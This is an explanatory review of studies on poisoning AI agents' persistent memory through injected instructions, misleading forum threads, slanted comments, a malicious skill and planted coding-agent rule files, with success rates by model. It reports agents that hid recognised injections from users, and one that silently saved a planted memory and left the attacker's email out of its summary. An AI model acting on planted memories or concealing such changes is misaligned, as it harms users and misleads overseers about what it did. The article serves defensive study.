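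The benchmark has 288 cases, made by combining 24 attack templates with 12 settings such as email, finance and shared documents. They cover twelve kinds of attack against users, the owners of a project or workspace, and people outside it. In 96 cases, the attack is a direct instruction from a collaborator with few privileges. In the other 192, it is in outside content. The researchers ran every case three times on OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both models from 2025, for a total of 3,456 episodes.

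In the first session, the researchers checked whether the complete rule had entered persistent memory. If it hadn't, they gave the agent one follow-up. Only episodes with a retained rule went on to the second session, where the task didn't mention the attacker's choice or ask the agent to look anything up.

| Agent and model | Indirect: rule retained | Indirect: adopted, if retained | Direct: rule retained | Direct: adopted, if retained |
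|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 87.5% | 75.0% |

Across all exposures, including those in which the agent retained nothing, adoption rates were therefore 49% to 63% for indirect injection and 66% to 77% for direct injection. The choice of agent made more difference than the choice of model. With indirect injection, OpenClaw's conditional adoption rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than Claude Code's when both used GPT-5, and 17 points higher when both used Gemini.

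Most of the successful attacks were hard to notice. In 55.7% of the indirect episodes with a retained rule, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the user's task and showed no looping, contradictions or other odd behaviour. These were about four in five of the episodes in which it adopted the choice. Attacks on project settings and shared documents had the highest adoption rates, at 85% each. Attempts to make the agent waste resources had the lowest, at 35%, and were the easiest to spot, with visible anomalies in 31% of episodes.

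The researchers warn against comparing the direct and indirect sets closely because they contain different cases. For example, all the attacks on outsiders are indirect. A rough calculation from the published breakdown, limited to the eight kinds of attack that occur in both sets, lowers indirect adoption to about 72% for OpenClaw and 58% for Claude Code, which widens the gap with direct injection. The attacks on outsiders therefore don't explain the gap, although the remaining cases still differ in wording and in which ones the agents retained.

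A larger problem with applying these results to a forum post is that the first session's task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention. In the indirect cases, the attacker's rule was in an imported file, and the user unwittingly told the agent to follow it. An agent browsing a forum in the background gets no such instruction. The benchmark also turned off OpenClaw's memory search and restored selected memory files, so it didn't test whether OpenClaw would have found the rule among hundreds of other notes. GPT-5 judged all the results, including its own.

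### Delay, relevance and images

In separate tests, the researchers exposed agents once, without the follow-up, and ran the later task whether or not the agent had saved the rule. The rule was to put a particular option first in a ranking. On Claude Code, they inserted zero, two or four unrelated sessions between the exposure and the ranking task. With GPT-5, the agent adopted the attacker's choice in 35% of all cases with no sessions in between and in 30% with four. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adoption fell from 25% to 20%.

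For each model, nine of the 120 cases stopped working between the first test and the last, and three that had failed at first started working. Four sessions is a short delay for an agent that somebody uses every day, so the tests don't show how many cases would still work after a month.

Relevance had a stronger effect than delay. When the researchers described the attacker's option as a good match for the category the user had asked about, adoption was 25 percentage points higher in OpenClaw and 20 points higher in Claude Code than when they described it as a poor match. When the later task was an unrelated summary, adoption was 5% in OpenClaw and 2.5% in Claude Code. In another test, the researchers took a rule about a project setting and changed the field stating which record it applied to, so that it no longer matched the task. Retention fell by 20 points with both models, but the agents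 still adopted many of the rules they had kept.

The instruction can also be in an image. The researchers put one inside a seller's product image on static copies of web pages and showed the pages to Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5. In a new session, the agent ranked the attacker's option first in 40% of 240 cases. It did so 42.5% of the time when the same words appeared as ordinary text, and 2.5% of the time when the image contained no instruction. A filter that reads only a page's text would miss the instruction in the image.

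In each of the two attack conditions, the model gave the attacker's ranking in six cases where the researchers had found no retained rule. They suggest that their memory check missed something, or that the attack influenced the model in some other way. But the model also gave that ranking six times with clean images, so its own mistakes could explain these cases.

### Authority, retention and adoption

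*MemHarmBench* distinguishes three things that a single success rate combines: whether the source had the right to set a rule (authority), whether the rule is in memory (retention), and whether a later decision follows it (adoption). A user who asks an agent always to book aisle seats has the authority to set that rule and wants it retained and adopted. A stranger's rule can also be retained and adopted, even though the stranger had no authority to set it.

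In a direct injection, the main question is whether the attacker has the authority to give instructions, because the attacker writes from the user's position. In an indirect injection within one session, the model decides both whether the source has that authority and whether to adopt its rule. It may decide wrongly, but the source is still in its context as evidence. In a cross-session injection, the agent might save the rule to memory on Monday and adopt it on Thursday, when the saved note may no longer show who set it.

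This also explains why indirect text can work almost as well as direct text once it is in memory. The retention rates in the table differ by only 0 to 8 percentage points between the two routes, in an experiment where the user's own request helped get the outside rule into memory. Gadgil and colleagues tried and failed to have outside content rewrite instruction files, which suggests that writing to memory can be much harder without that help. In the later session, the agent is less likely to resist an entry that looks like any other preference, and it can't ignore all its stored preferences without losing most of the benefit of having a memory.

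## Can ordinary posts do this without any hidden instruction?

The forum post about the login library only made a recommendation, but many of the attacks described so far contained instructions to save something, follow a rule or put a particular option first. Zhang and colleagues used no such instructions. They tested whether an agent would absorb a false claim from a forum thread because the thread looked credible, and whether the claim would still affect its answers in a new session. The agent did absorb the claim, but the claim affected the new session only when the user had asked the agent to save notes.

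### The forum and the false claims

The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook from the site's open-source code so that real agents wouldn't see the false posts. Each run had its own topic channel, so nothing left over from earlier runs could affect it. Five OpenClaw agents read the forum during heartbeats. All ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with the same tools and settings, and only their persona files differed. The five personas were bold, sceptical, cheerful, curious and wise. The bold one favours action and isn't afraid of being wrong, while the sceptical one asks for sources and questions popular opinions.

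The agents encountered nine misleading threads, three each on software, finance and academic topics. In the software threads, people recommended a real authentication package in a version with a known security flaw, although a slightly later version was safe. In the finance threads, they compared two invented cryptocurrency services and favoured the one with an undisclosed weakness. In the academic threads, they praised a paper that doesn't exist, complete with authors, a conference and an identifier.

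Later, the user asked which version to install, which service to choose or which papers to cite. Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers, and counted one as misled if the agent either recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk or cited the invented paper.

### Agreement, authority and repetition

In one set of tests, the user asked their question right after the heartbeat, in the same session. The thread was still in the agent's context, so these tests measure how persuasive the thread was but don't test persistent memory.

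Zhang and colleagues varied two signs of credibility: whether the post's author was a moderator or an ordinary user, and whether the comments all supported the claim or included at least one doubt. The threads misled agents most when a moderator had written the post and all the comments supported it. Much of the effect remained when an ordinary user had written the post, but it fell sharply when any comment expressed doubt, even if the author was a moderator. The drop was largest for the invented papers. An attacker can fake agreement by opening several accounts, which is easier than becoming a moderator.

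It is less clear what the agents were responding to. In every thread without consensus, a commenter had raised a doubt, so it may have been the doubt that protected the agents, rather than the lack of consensus. A thread with no comments would have helped to separate these explanations. The agents may also have been responding to repetition, since threads where everyone agrees tend to repeat the same version number or product name.

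Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated repetition from agreement. They showed 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about an invented person, company or event and asked which value was correct. Both values were equally plausible, but each table came with an invented source. The models trusted government agencies more than newspapers, and newspapers more than private individuals or social media accounts. They also leaned towards accounts with more followers. The researchers measured this preference as

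*SP* = *P*(*A* | tables with sources) − *P*(*A* | tables without sources),

where *P*(*A*) is the probability that the model gives to the answer in table *A*. They then strengthened the case for a social media claim that contradicted a government agency. Showing the claim twice, under two account names, shifted the preference by an average of 34 percentage points, enough to reverse it. Showing it twice under the same name shifted it by 30 points and also reversed it. But when the claim appeared once, with both names above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government.

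So the models responded mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. These were older models forced to choose between tables, and forum threads are more complex, but repetition could well explain part of what Zhang and colleagues call consensus. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences.

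*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) also found that the amount of false material mattered. It tested 12 models on recommendations for 225 kinds of purchase. The researchers replaced a real brand in real search results with an invented one and added no instructions. When they changed only the top result, the two most susceptible models recommended the invented brand in 27% of cases. The same page had almost no effect when it appeared lower in the results. When they changed the top three results, the rate ranged from 13% to 74% across models. The models recommended the invented brand least often where they knew the real brands well, as with phones, and most often for restaurants.

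When models did recommend the invented brand, they often cited supporting community discussion that appeared in none of the pages. Luo and Chen's tests didn't involve memory, but an agent that saved such an answer would also save the made-up discussion.

### Persona and web search

With a moderator's post and unanimous comments, the agents' personas made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' same-session tests:

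| Persona | Misled, no web search | Misled, web search available |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bold | 61% | 61% |
| Cheerful | 58% | 53% |
| Curious | 50% | 50% |
| Wise | 50% | 47% |
| Sceptical | 17% | 11% |

The percentages are consistent with 36 runs per figure, so small differences in the middle of the table mean little. The gap between the sceptical agent and the others is too wide to be due to chance.

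Telling a model to be sceptical doesn't always protect it. When Luo and Chen prompted commercial closed models to be sceptical, the rate at which the models recommended invented brands rose by an average of 24 percentage points. Letting models reason before answering also made things worse in the two models they tested. The prompt result doesn't contradict the persona result, because a persona and a one-off prompt are different interventions, and the tasks and models differed too. But together the results make the sceptical persona look more like something that happened to suit one model than a general remedy.

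Access to web search barely helped in the same-session tests, lowering the misled rate from 47% to 44% on average across the personas. It helped most with the invented papers, where the rate fell from 38% to 27%, but in finance the rate rose from 48% to 55%. The agents decided whether to search, and some didn't, while others searched and still believed the thread.

### From the session into the notes

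To test whether the claims would last, Zhang and colleagues kept the most persuasive kind of thread and added a reset. The agent read the thread during a heartbeat and then did some unrelated tasks. The user then prompted it to save its notes, with wording that ranged from a passing hint to an explicit request. The researchers checked the notes, started a new session and asked the test question without mentioning the forum.

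| What the user asked for | Claim saved | Misled, no search | Misled, search available | Misled among saved claims: no search / search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| A casual note of anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 11% | 67% / 42% |
| What the agent had learned that day | 40% | 24% | 11% | 61% / 28% |
| Everything important | 64% | 42% | 22% | 66% / 34% |
| A review of the session, with useful findings saved to MEMORY.md | 91% | 76% | 42% | 83% / 46% |

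The last column is calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with 45 runs per row, one for each combination of persona and claim. The calculation assumes that an agent was misled only if it had saved the claim.

The top row supports that assumption. When nothing was saved, no agent recommended a vulnerable version, picked the flawed service or cited an invented paper in the new session, so the model's own ignorance can't explain the errors in the rows below. Mao and colleagues' tests with users' claims had no such clean baseline.

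None of the save requests mentioned the forum or the false claim. Stronger requests worked mainly by getting more claims into the notes. Once a claim was in the notes, it misled the agent about two times in three under the three milder requests, and five times in six under the strongest. The higher rate may be because only the strongest request named MEMORY.md, which loads in every session.

The zero in the top row may also understate the risk, because OpenClaw's automatic memory flush needs no request from the user. Zhang and colleagues didn't separately measure what a flush would do with a false post. But the flush prompt they reproduce resembles the firmer requests in the table, so a long session could plausibly produce the same result as those requests.

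Search helped more here than in the same-session tests. After the strongest save request, it cut the misled rate from 73% to 20% in finance, from 73% to 47% for academic references, and from 80% to 60% for software. It is odd that software had the smallest drop, because it was the only subject on which public security advisories could have corrected the agent. Perhaps the agents didn't check version numbers that their own notes described as tested. In finance, a search for an invented service would have found nothing, and agents may give that more weight when they have only a short note than when they have a whole thread of satisfied customers.

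### One false post among twenty

In these tests, the agent's heartbeat sent it to a single thread. An agent that browses a real forum reads many posts, most of them harmless. Zhang and colleagues therefore also placed the false post in a channel with 19 ordinary ones and kept adding more. OpenClaw could remove old tool results from the context as the session grew.

When the user made the strongest save request, the agents now saved the false claim to their notes in 29% of runs. The claim misled them in 18% of runs without search and 11% with search. Milder requests led them to save the claim in 9% to 18% of runs, and it misled them in 4% to 11% without search. The agents again saved nothing when the user made no save request.

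Reading the whole channel protected the agents mainly by making them less likely to save the claim. With the strongest request, they saved it in 41 of 45 runs when they read one thread and in 13 of 45 when they read the whole channel, a drop of about two thirds. A saved claim then misled them in 34 of the 41 single-thread runs (83%) and 8 of the 13 whole-channel runs (62%). With search, the figures were 46% and 38%. The other posts therefore reduced how often a saved claim misled the agents by about a quarter at most. Even that reduction is uncertain because, with only 13 saved claims, the true rate behind the 62% could be anywhere between about 36% and 82%.

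After the strongest request, finance claims got into the notes in 60% of runs, compared with 13% for each of the other subjects. The finance threads were also by far the longest, with detailed comparisons and long replies. They may have been saved because they took up more of the feed, and a long thread on software might have been saved as often.

These experiments were small. They used only nine claims, and repeated runs of one claim are less informative than runs of different claims. They tested a single model on the January 2026 release of OpenClaw. The same model judged the answers, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. A newer model might be more careful, while an attacker who adapts posts to the agent's habits might succeed more often than these fixed posts did. The results therefore show that ordinary posts can influence an agent this way, but they give only a weak estimate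 of how often it works today.

### Slanted comments and an attacker's skill

*MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, prepared for a 2027 conference) reports a much higher figure. On average, the attacker's opinion appeared in 91% to 99% of answers, depending on the model. As in the forum tests, the planted comments contained no instructions to the agent. But for the attack to work, the user also had to install a skill that the attacker had published. A skill is an add-on that teaches an agent a task, in this case summarising social media feeds.

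The agent ran a May 2026 version of OpenClaw and read a local social network that the researchers had filled with material based on Reddit discussions. The attacker's comments argued for particular positions on brands, celebrity dating rumours, US policy and electoral candidates. The skill summarised the whole feed, but it selected the attacker's comments for memory and recorded them in a format that made them relevant to later questions. The researchers then asked the agent for a recommendation or an opinion and measured how often the answer matched the attacker's position. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and the researchers corrected its verdicts where their own checks gave a different result.

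Agents without any planted memories also took the attacker's side some of the time, because many questions offered only two sides. Six of the seven models agreed with the attacker in 98% of cases on average, up from 18% without the attack. For GPT-5.5, agreement rose from 42% to 91%. That increase of about 49 percentage points is still large, but only about half the headline figure.

Seo and colleagues then removed parts of the skill and repeated the tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model the attack had worked best on. The table compares the results with the same model's results without an attack.

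| Agreement with the attacker's side | Brands | Celebrity rumours | Politics | Public figures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 27% | 45% | 8% | 6.5% |
| Slanted comments, without the skill's selection or record format | 22% | 6% | 3% | 13% |
| Slanted comments with the selection only | 83% | 14% | 85% | 84.5% |
| Full attack | 100% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Without the skill's two special features, the attacker's comments did not stand out from the ordinary ones. Agreement was lower than with no attack in every category except public figures. Selecting the attacker's comments for memory was enough to raise agreement above 80% in three categories. The celebrity rumours also needed the record format, which suggests that the agent had stored them but mostly failed to use them.

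A smaller test, with no attacker, comes closer to what an ordinary reader's agent would do. Seo and colleagues took 120 real Reddit discussions, had the agent save a summary of each, and then asked it a question on the same topic. The answers took the side under test in 45% of cases with an empty memory, 55% after a summary of all the comments, and 73% after a summary of comments from only one side. The ten-point rise from the mixed comments could be chance in a sample of this size, but the rise from the one-sided comments is too large to be chance. Results for the separate categories are noisy because each had only 30 discussions. In politics, for example, the mixed comments had more effect than the one-sided ones.

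The effect is weaker when the model's training already covers the subject. When Seo and colleagues stored records in favour of 200 conspiracy theories about famous events, the share of answers endorsing the theory rose from 0.5% to 28%. When they replaced the famous names with invented ones, the share was 63%. This matches Luo and Chen's finding about familiar brands and suggests that an agent is easier to mislead about an obscure library or a local business than about a well-known fact.

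### How the two results fit together

The gap between 18% and more than 90% comes mostly from what the attacker controls. In the mixed-feed tests by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker wrote a thread but had no control over whether the agent saved it. In the full attack by Seo and colleagues, the attacker had already used the skill to take control of memory writing. Their results of 91% to 99% show that selected, well-placed memories can strongly influence the opinions of several newer models, but they don't measure how often ordinary comments would get into memory.

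The lower figures are the better guide for that, and even the 18% depends on an explicit request to go through the session and save useful findings. A request only to jot down anything interesting is closer to the 4% case. But these rates are per false post and per agent. A public post can reach thousands of agents, and one agent may browse for months, so a low rate is enough for an attacker who doesn't care which user is affected.

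Anyone can check that a recommendation of a vulnerable software version is wrong, but an answer that leans towards one car brand or candidate may contain no false statement. That makes the lean harder to notice and harder to count as damage. Seo and colleagues found that it carried over into emails drafted for the user. When the user's stated opinion opposed the one in memory, GPT-5.5's drafts weakened the user's opinion in 87% to 100% of cases.

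Both studies suggest that most ordinary falsehoods are stopped when the agent writes to memory, because it saves only a few of the things it reads. This protection is accidental, and it weakens when false material fills more of the feed, when the user asks for thorough notes, or when a third party decides what the notes contain. Seo and colleagues propose a filter that checks entries as they are written.

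### Injection or misinformation?

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is prompt injection. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) defines an injection as an attacker's attempt to redirect a system by placing an instruction in untrusted content. Untrusted content may still legitimately supply facts and guidance for the task. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) likewise counts something as an injection only if the model follows embedded instructions. By these definitions, a forum thread that praises the wrong version of a library is misinformation rather than prompt injection.

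There is a good argument for the narrow definition. An agent that reads the web has to use information from strangers, even to compare two libraries. A model that obeys a command in a web page breaks a rule about who may give it orders, and a developer can train it to keep that rule. The rule wouldn't stop it from believing a false review, because that is a mistake in judging evidence, which a person might also make. Under a definition that covers both, every mistaken blog post would also be a possible attack.

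Others use a broader definition. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* describes a taxonomy in which hidden commands, misleading framing and poisoned memory are separate classes of one threat to agents. This view focuses on the attacker's aim of placing text on a page to steer somebody else's agent, whether that text is an order or an opinion. Orders and opinions can be hard to tell apart in practice. Several of the software threads in the forum tests specified which version all teams should adopt, which reads as ordinary advice among colleagues but could also pass for an instruction.

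The wider view has the stronger case on testing. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) reports that the injection benchmarks it reviews all use commands and that the corresponding defences all look for them. Its own experiments use safety warnings that lead an agent to choose what the attacker wants. A search for commands can miss a lot. Seo and colleagues found that a filter based on a language model flagged all 7,000 of their comments when each began with an explicit instruction about memory, but only seven without it.

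Attackers may lose little by leaving out commands. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tried to move a chosen business to the top of a model's recommendations by editing one web page in a fixed set of search results. They succeeded in 62 of 124 trials across Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Ready-made lists and plain claims about rankings generally worked better than directives, though how much better depended on the model. The trials covered only eight combinations of model and question, and none involved memory.

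*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. Its definition begins with embedded instructions, but the failure it describes occurs when an attacker's content influences reasoning or action "as though it carried instruction authority". Under this definition, whether the text is phrased as an instruction matters less than how much authority the agent gives it.

A claim's standing can change between sessions. If the developer's agent reads the thread and reports on Monday that some forum users recommend a certain version, it has passed on misinformation but identified the source. If it instead records that version as the team's standard and installs it on Thursday, it has treated a stranger's opinion as the developer's policy. A security team should treat that as a failure of the memory system whether the thread was malicious or just mistaken, because the fix is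 the same.

### What memory adds to a false claim

A false claim can also stay in memory after it has been corrected online. A moderator may delete the thread, or somebody may reply with a link to the security advisory, but neither changes the agent's note. This matters because a single comment expressing doubt made a large difference in the same-session tests. A one-line note is too short to include such a comment, and if the comment appears after the heartbeat, the agent may never see it.

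Moving a claim into the notes may make it more persuasive. When Zhang and colleagues tested agents with unanimous comments, a moderator's post and no web search, the agents were misled in 47% of runs while the threads were still in context. With the same personas and claims, they were misled in 76% of runs after the strongest save request and a reset, counting the few runs in which they had saved nothing. One explanation is that the agents trusted their own notes more than a forum. But the user had also asked them to save useful findings, which invited them to treat the claim as one, and the difference nearly disappeared when search was available, at 44% and 42%. The researchers didn't design the tests for this comparison, so the effect is only a possibility worth testing.

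Zhang and colleagues compare what happened to their agents with the sleeper effect in people, in which a message keeps its influence after people forget that it came from a poor source. They trace the idea to a 1951 study of credibility. Schuster and colleagues recount that Americans in that study found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. People can also come to believe a statement because they have heard it repeatedly, and they can adopt details from other witnesses as their own memories.

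The comparison with human memory is helpful, but it isn't an explanation. People gradually forget where they learned something, and a reminder may bring it back. An agent's note loses the source in one step, when the memory writer leaves it out, and after a reset the model can't recover it unless it can find the old transcript. But a developer can require every note to name its source, which nobody can do for human memory. Even that may not be enough, since naming the source in the entry made only a modest difference in Zhan and colleagues' tests.

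## What happens when a page tells the agent to remember something?

In the forum tests, no false claim reached the agent's notes unless the user asked for notes. But a document can itself contain such a request, aimed at whatever part of the system writes the memory. When Pulipaka and colleagues tried this in May 2026, GPT-5.5 saved false preferences, beliefs and personal details in 99.8% of cases, although its user had only asked a question about the document. Two months later, however, Gadgil and colleagues reported that they couldn't reliably change coding agents' memory files from outside. Both findings are probably sound, because the experiments differed in the attack, the type of memory and the software around the model.

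### The documents and the false memories

Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 test cases, each pairing a document with a false memory. The documents include news articles, court decisions, patents, emails, tweets and source code. In 500 cases, which the researchers call behaviour goals, the memory concerns the user, for example a favourite brand, a political opinion, or a debt the user doesn't have. The other 200, called action goals, concern how an agent should work, for example that it should send a copy of each finished report to an outside address. In every case the user asks a realistic question about the document.

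The main attack inserts a different false memory into the same fixed text each time. The researchers found this text with an automated search, in which a model proposed versions and then, in a separate role, commented on why they had failed. They kept the versions that worked on a small stand-in model, then picked the best by testing them on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The search used different documents from the main tests. For comparison, the researchers also ran a simpler attack from an earlier project, which puts the false memory into an invented user review.

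### How often the models saved them

These are the write rates for the main attack. The assistant decides what to save in the "tool" columns, while a separate model does so in the "manager" columns.

| Model | Behaviour goals, tool | Behaviour goals, manager | Action goals, tool | Action goals, manager |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
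| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The margins of error are at most about four points either way for behaviour goals and seven for action goals. (DeepSeek's 96.2% is less certain than that, because an appendix gives the same figure as 82.2%.)

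With the memory tool and behaviour goals, the simpler attack worked in 3% of cases on GPT-5.4, 4% on GPT-5.5 and none on Sonnet, but in 62% to 79% on Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek. Testing only this attack would have made GPT-5.5 look very safe. With a separate manager, the attack never worked in more than 5.4% of cases on any model.

A separate manager lowers the rates because the false memory must first appear in the assistant's reply. The manager in these tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was the most permissive of the five the researchers tried. In a sample of 70 cases, replacing it with Claude Haiku 4.5 cut GPT-5.5's write rate from 52.9% to 11.4%. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the choice of manager matters more than the choice of assistant, but their results support this only if Sonnet is excluded. Averaged over the five managers, the assistants' write rates range from 11% for Sonnet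 to 57% for DeepSeek. The range across managers is narrower, from 24% to 64%.

The researchers chose the final attack text for its success against an earlier Sonnet, so Sonnet's resistance isn't a side effect of how they made the attack. But Sonnet resisted action goals far more than behaviour goals. The researchers' preparation for the tests of later sessions helps to explain this difference. They asked each model directly, as its user, to save some of the same false memories, and Sonnet saved 93% of the behaviour goals and 56.5% of the action goals. It therefore rejected many action goals even when the user asked, and many more when the request came from a document.

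GPT-5.4, by contrast, saved 83% of the behaviour goals when its user asked and 99.4% in response to the attack text, so an attacker's optimised wording worked better than a plain request from the user. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, at 68% and 96.2%. The direct requests covered only a subset of the goals, which makes small gaps unreliable, but these gaps are large.

### What the user would have seen

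When Sonnet saved nothing, it often told the user why. It openly refused in 42% of its failed behaviour cases and 61% of its failed action cases, compared with 0.4% and 2% for GPT-5.5. In examples from tests with a defence, GPT-5.5 and Kimi recognised the injection in their private reasoning but didn't mention it in the reply, so the user wouldn't have known that the document was malicious.

When the attack did work on Sonnet, the reply typically opened by confirming that it had saved a memory, which an attentive user might question. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang and colleagues describe a run of OpenClaw on GPT-5.4 in which the agent gave no sign at all. The user asked through the chat service Discord for a summary of four unread emails, one of which came from the attacker and posed as a note the user had written to themselves. The agent wrote the memory the attacker wanted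 into the user's profile file, then summarised only the other three emails. Discord showed only the chat messages, and none of them mentioned the change. This single example gives no success rate, but it shows that the attack can work on a memory made of ordinary files.

### What the memories did later

For the later sessions, Pulipaka and colleagues stored the false memories themselves, using wording that a model had produced when asked to save them. They did this because Sonnet would have saved too few false memories for a fair comparison. They tested behaviour goals in conversations of three to six turns and action goals in simulated OpenClaw workspaces. Half the requests were on a topic close to the false memory, and half were unrelated.

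When a second model chose which memories to load, it picked the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once in the assistant's context, the memory also had more effect on related requests than on unrelated ones. For behaviour goals, between 42% (GPT-5.4) and 85% (DeepSeek) of related answers showed its influence across the six models, compared with 0% to 6% in unrelated conversations. For action goals, agents carried out or attempted the attacker's aim in 60% (Sonnet) to 89% (Gemini) of related tasks and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones.

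The figures for conversations count every answer that the memory detectably influenced, even slightly. Depending on the model, between 63% and 84% of these answers received one of the two stronger grades, meaning the memory had materially shaped the answer. A language model assigned the grades. Its grades matched human judgements on 97.5% of the agent tasks but agreed less closely on conversations, so the figures for agent tasks are more reliable.

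### Why a plausible preference works

Pulipaka and colleagues call the main cause "contextual assimilation", meaning that the model mistakes the false memory for useful background. A memory that the user avoids a certain food, or that a company wants its reports archived in a certain place, doesn't conflict with a request for a recipe or a report, so the model can satisfy both the user and the attacker in one answer. The model also has little to check the memory against, because assistants store preferences so that users needn't repeat them. If the memory is unrelated to the request, the model can ignore it without making the answer worse.

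Models seem to resist planted content most when they can still see the strange document, and much less once the same content looks like the user's own rule. With the memory tool, false personal details were the hardest behaviour goals to plant in every model. Once in context, though, they influenced an average of 40% of answers across related and unrelated conversations, about as many as product promotions did and more than political opinions did. Models tended to treat an invented illness or money problem as a firm constraint and rebuild the answer around it. Similarly, among action goals, instructions to leak data were some of the hardest to plant, but once they were in memory, every model followed them more often than any other kind, Gemini in 67% of tasks and even Sonnet in 44%.

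How often agents acted on the false memory also depended on the setting. They did so in 27 of 30 server administration tasks, where running commands is routine, and in 5 of 54 tasks managing social media accounts.

In Xie and colleagues' shopping tests, planted preferences rarely worked because the agent already had criteria for its choice. An attacker can try planting several memories ahead of a later request. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that spreads small false preferences over emails, code comments and product descriptions. None of them looks serious, but when a risky request arrives later, the agent retrieves several together, and they make the risky action look like the user's habit. Pulipaka and colleagues tested only one malicious document per session, and they warn that several could do more damage.

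Agents that didn't follow a false memory rarely mentioned it. Sonnet openly refused in 49 of the 134 agent tasks in which it didn't pursue the planted goal, while each of the other models refused in 12 or fewer. Users of the other models would usually see a normal result, and the memory would remain for the next related request.

### From document to damage

The fairest measure of risk is the share of all cases in which the model saved the false memory, a later session loaded it, and the assistant acted on it. Pulipaka and colleagues calculated this share for five of the six models. The table shows the results for related requests under two ways of loading memories.

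| Model | Behaviour, second model selects | Behaviour, everything loads | Action, second model selects | Action, everything loads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 41% | 63% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 54% | 65% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 53% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 80% | 60% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69% | 77% | 66% | 65% |

For unrelated requests, the totals were at most 1% for behaviour goals and 5% for action goals when a second model selected the memories. These maximums rose to 5% and 11% when all memories were loaded.

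GPT-5.4 saved far more of the false behaviour memories than Sonnet did but relied on them less, and its total across all stages was lower, at 41% against Sonnet's 52%. A buyer who compared only write rates would rank the two models in the wrong order for this kind of attack. Sonnet did better on action goals, where its total was 3%.

These totals apply only when the user opens a document containing a well-made attack and later asks something related to the false memory. They don't measure how often anyone encounters such an attack. The underlying write rates resemble those for the memory tool, so an assistant with a separate manager would probably have lower totals.

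Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on live websites, choosing ones that had already succeeded in their own copies of the products. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 saved the false memory in 24 cases, Claude with Sonnet 4.6 in 24, and Kimi in 22. Because the attacks were selected this way, these figures aren't overall write rates for the products, and Sonnet could score 96% here after resisting nearly all the action goals in the main tests. The results show that attacks that worked in the copies nearly always worked in the originals, but the researchers didn't test whether attacks that failed in the copies would also fail on the live sites.

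### Coding agents and their memory files

Gadgil and colleagues set up a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with instruction files, notes on preferences and a small code library. The files included instructions for the agent to maintain them as part of its job and record anything useful for later sessions. Even so, early attempts to change the files through outside content did not easily succeed. The researchers suggest that the agents treated these files as privileged. But they don't report how many attempts they made or how often they succeeded, and their main experiment starts with the harmful text already in place. The difficulty of changing the files is therefore a preliminary observation that can't be compared with the measured 99.8%.

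Harmful text can also get into such files when a user copies instructions from a forum or a public repository, where developers commonly share them. The main experiment shows what could happen next. The researchers gave each agent a task, then an unrelated session, then a second task. GPT-5.5 followed a planted rule to recommend a particular credit card in all ten runs of the first task and nine of ten runs of the second. Opus 4.7 installed the vulnerable library in seven runs of the first task and nine of the second. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 each installed it in eight runs and then in one. Haiku, at least, installed it less often because it saw that the library was already there, not because it had become more cautious.

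The results also depended on what else was in memory. When an obviously malicious rule about private keys came first, Opus and GPT-5.5 never installed the vulnerable library. Without that rule, Opus installed it in 70% of first tasks and GPT-5.5 in 50%, in the same series of tests. The researchers suggest that the first attack made the models suspicious of the second.

Models could refuse to follow a planted rule and still leave it in their files. Opus was one of the most resistant models, but the planted text was still in its files at the end of 97% of runs, averaged over the three attacks. The figure was 87% for Haiku, 73% for GPT-5.5 and 50% for GPT-5.2. The two OpenAI models usually deleted the private-key rule and wrote a security rule in its place, while Opus left the private-key rule there in every run. Each condition had ten runs, so chance visibly affects these figures. Haiku's rate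 for the private-key attack, for example, was 80% in one set of runs and 60% in another with the same first task.

### Why the write rates differ

The quality of the attack explains some of the gap. On GPT-5.5, with the same memory tool and documents, the simple attack worked in 4% of cases and the optimised one in 99.8%. If Gadgil and colleagues' early attempts were closer to the simple kind, their failure would be expected from Pulipaka and colleagues' results. In a set of open models, attacks that worked received more attention (the internal weight a model gives to each part of its context) than attacks that failed. But wording that draws attention isn't enough by itself, since GPT-OSS-20B gave the planted text a fair amount of attention and never saved it.

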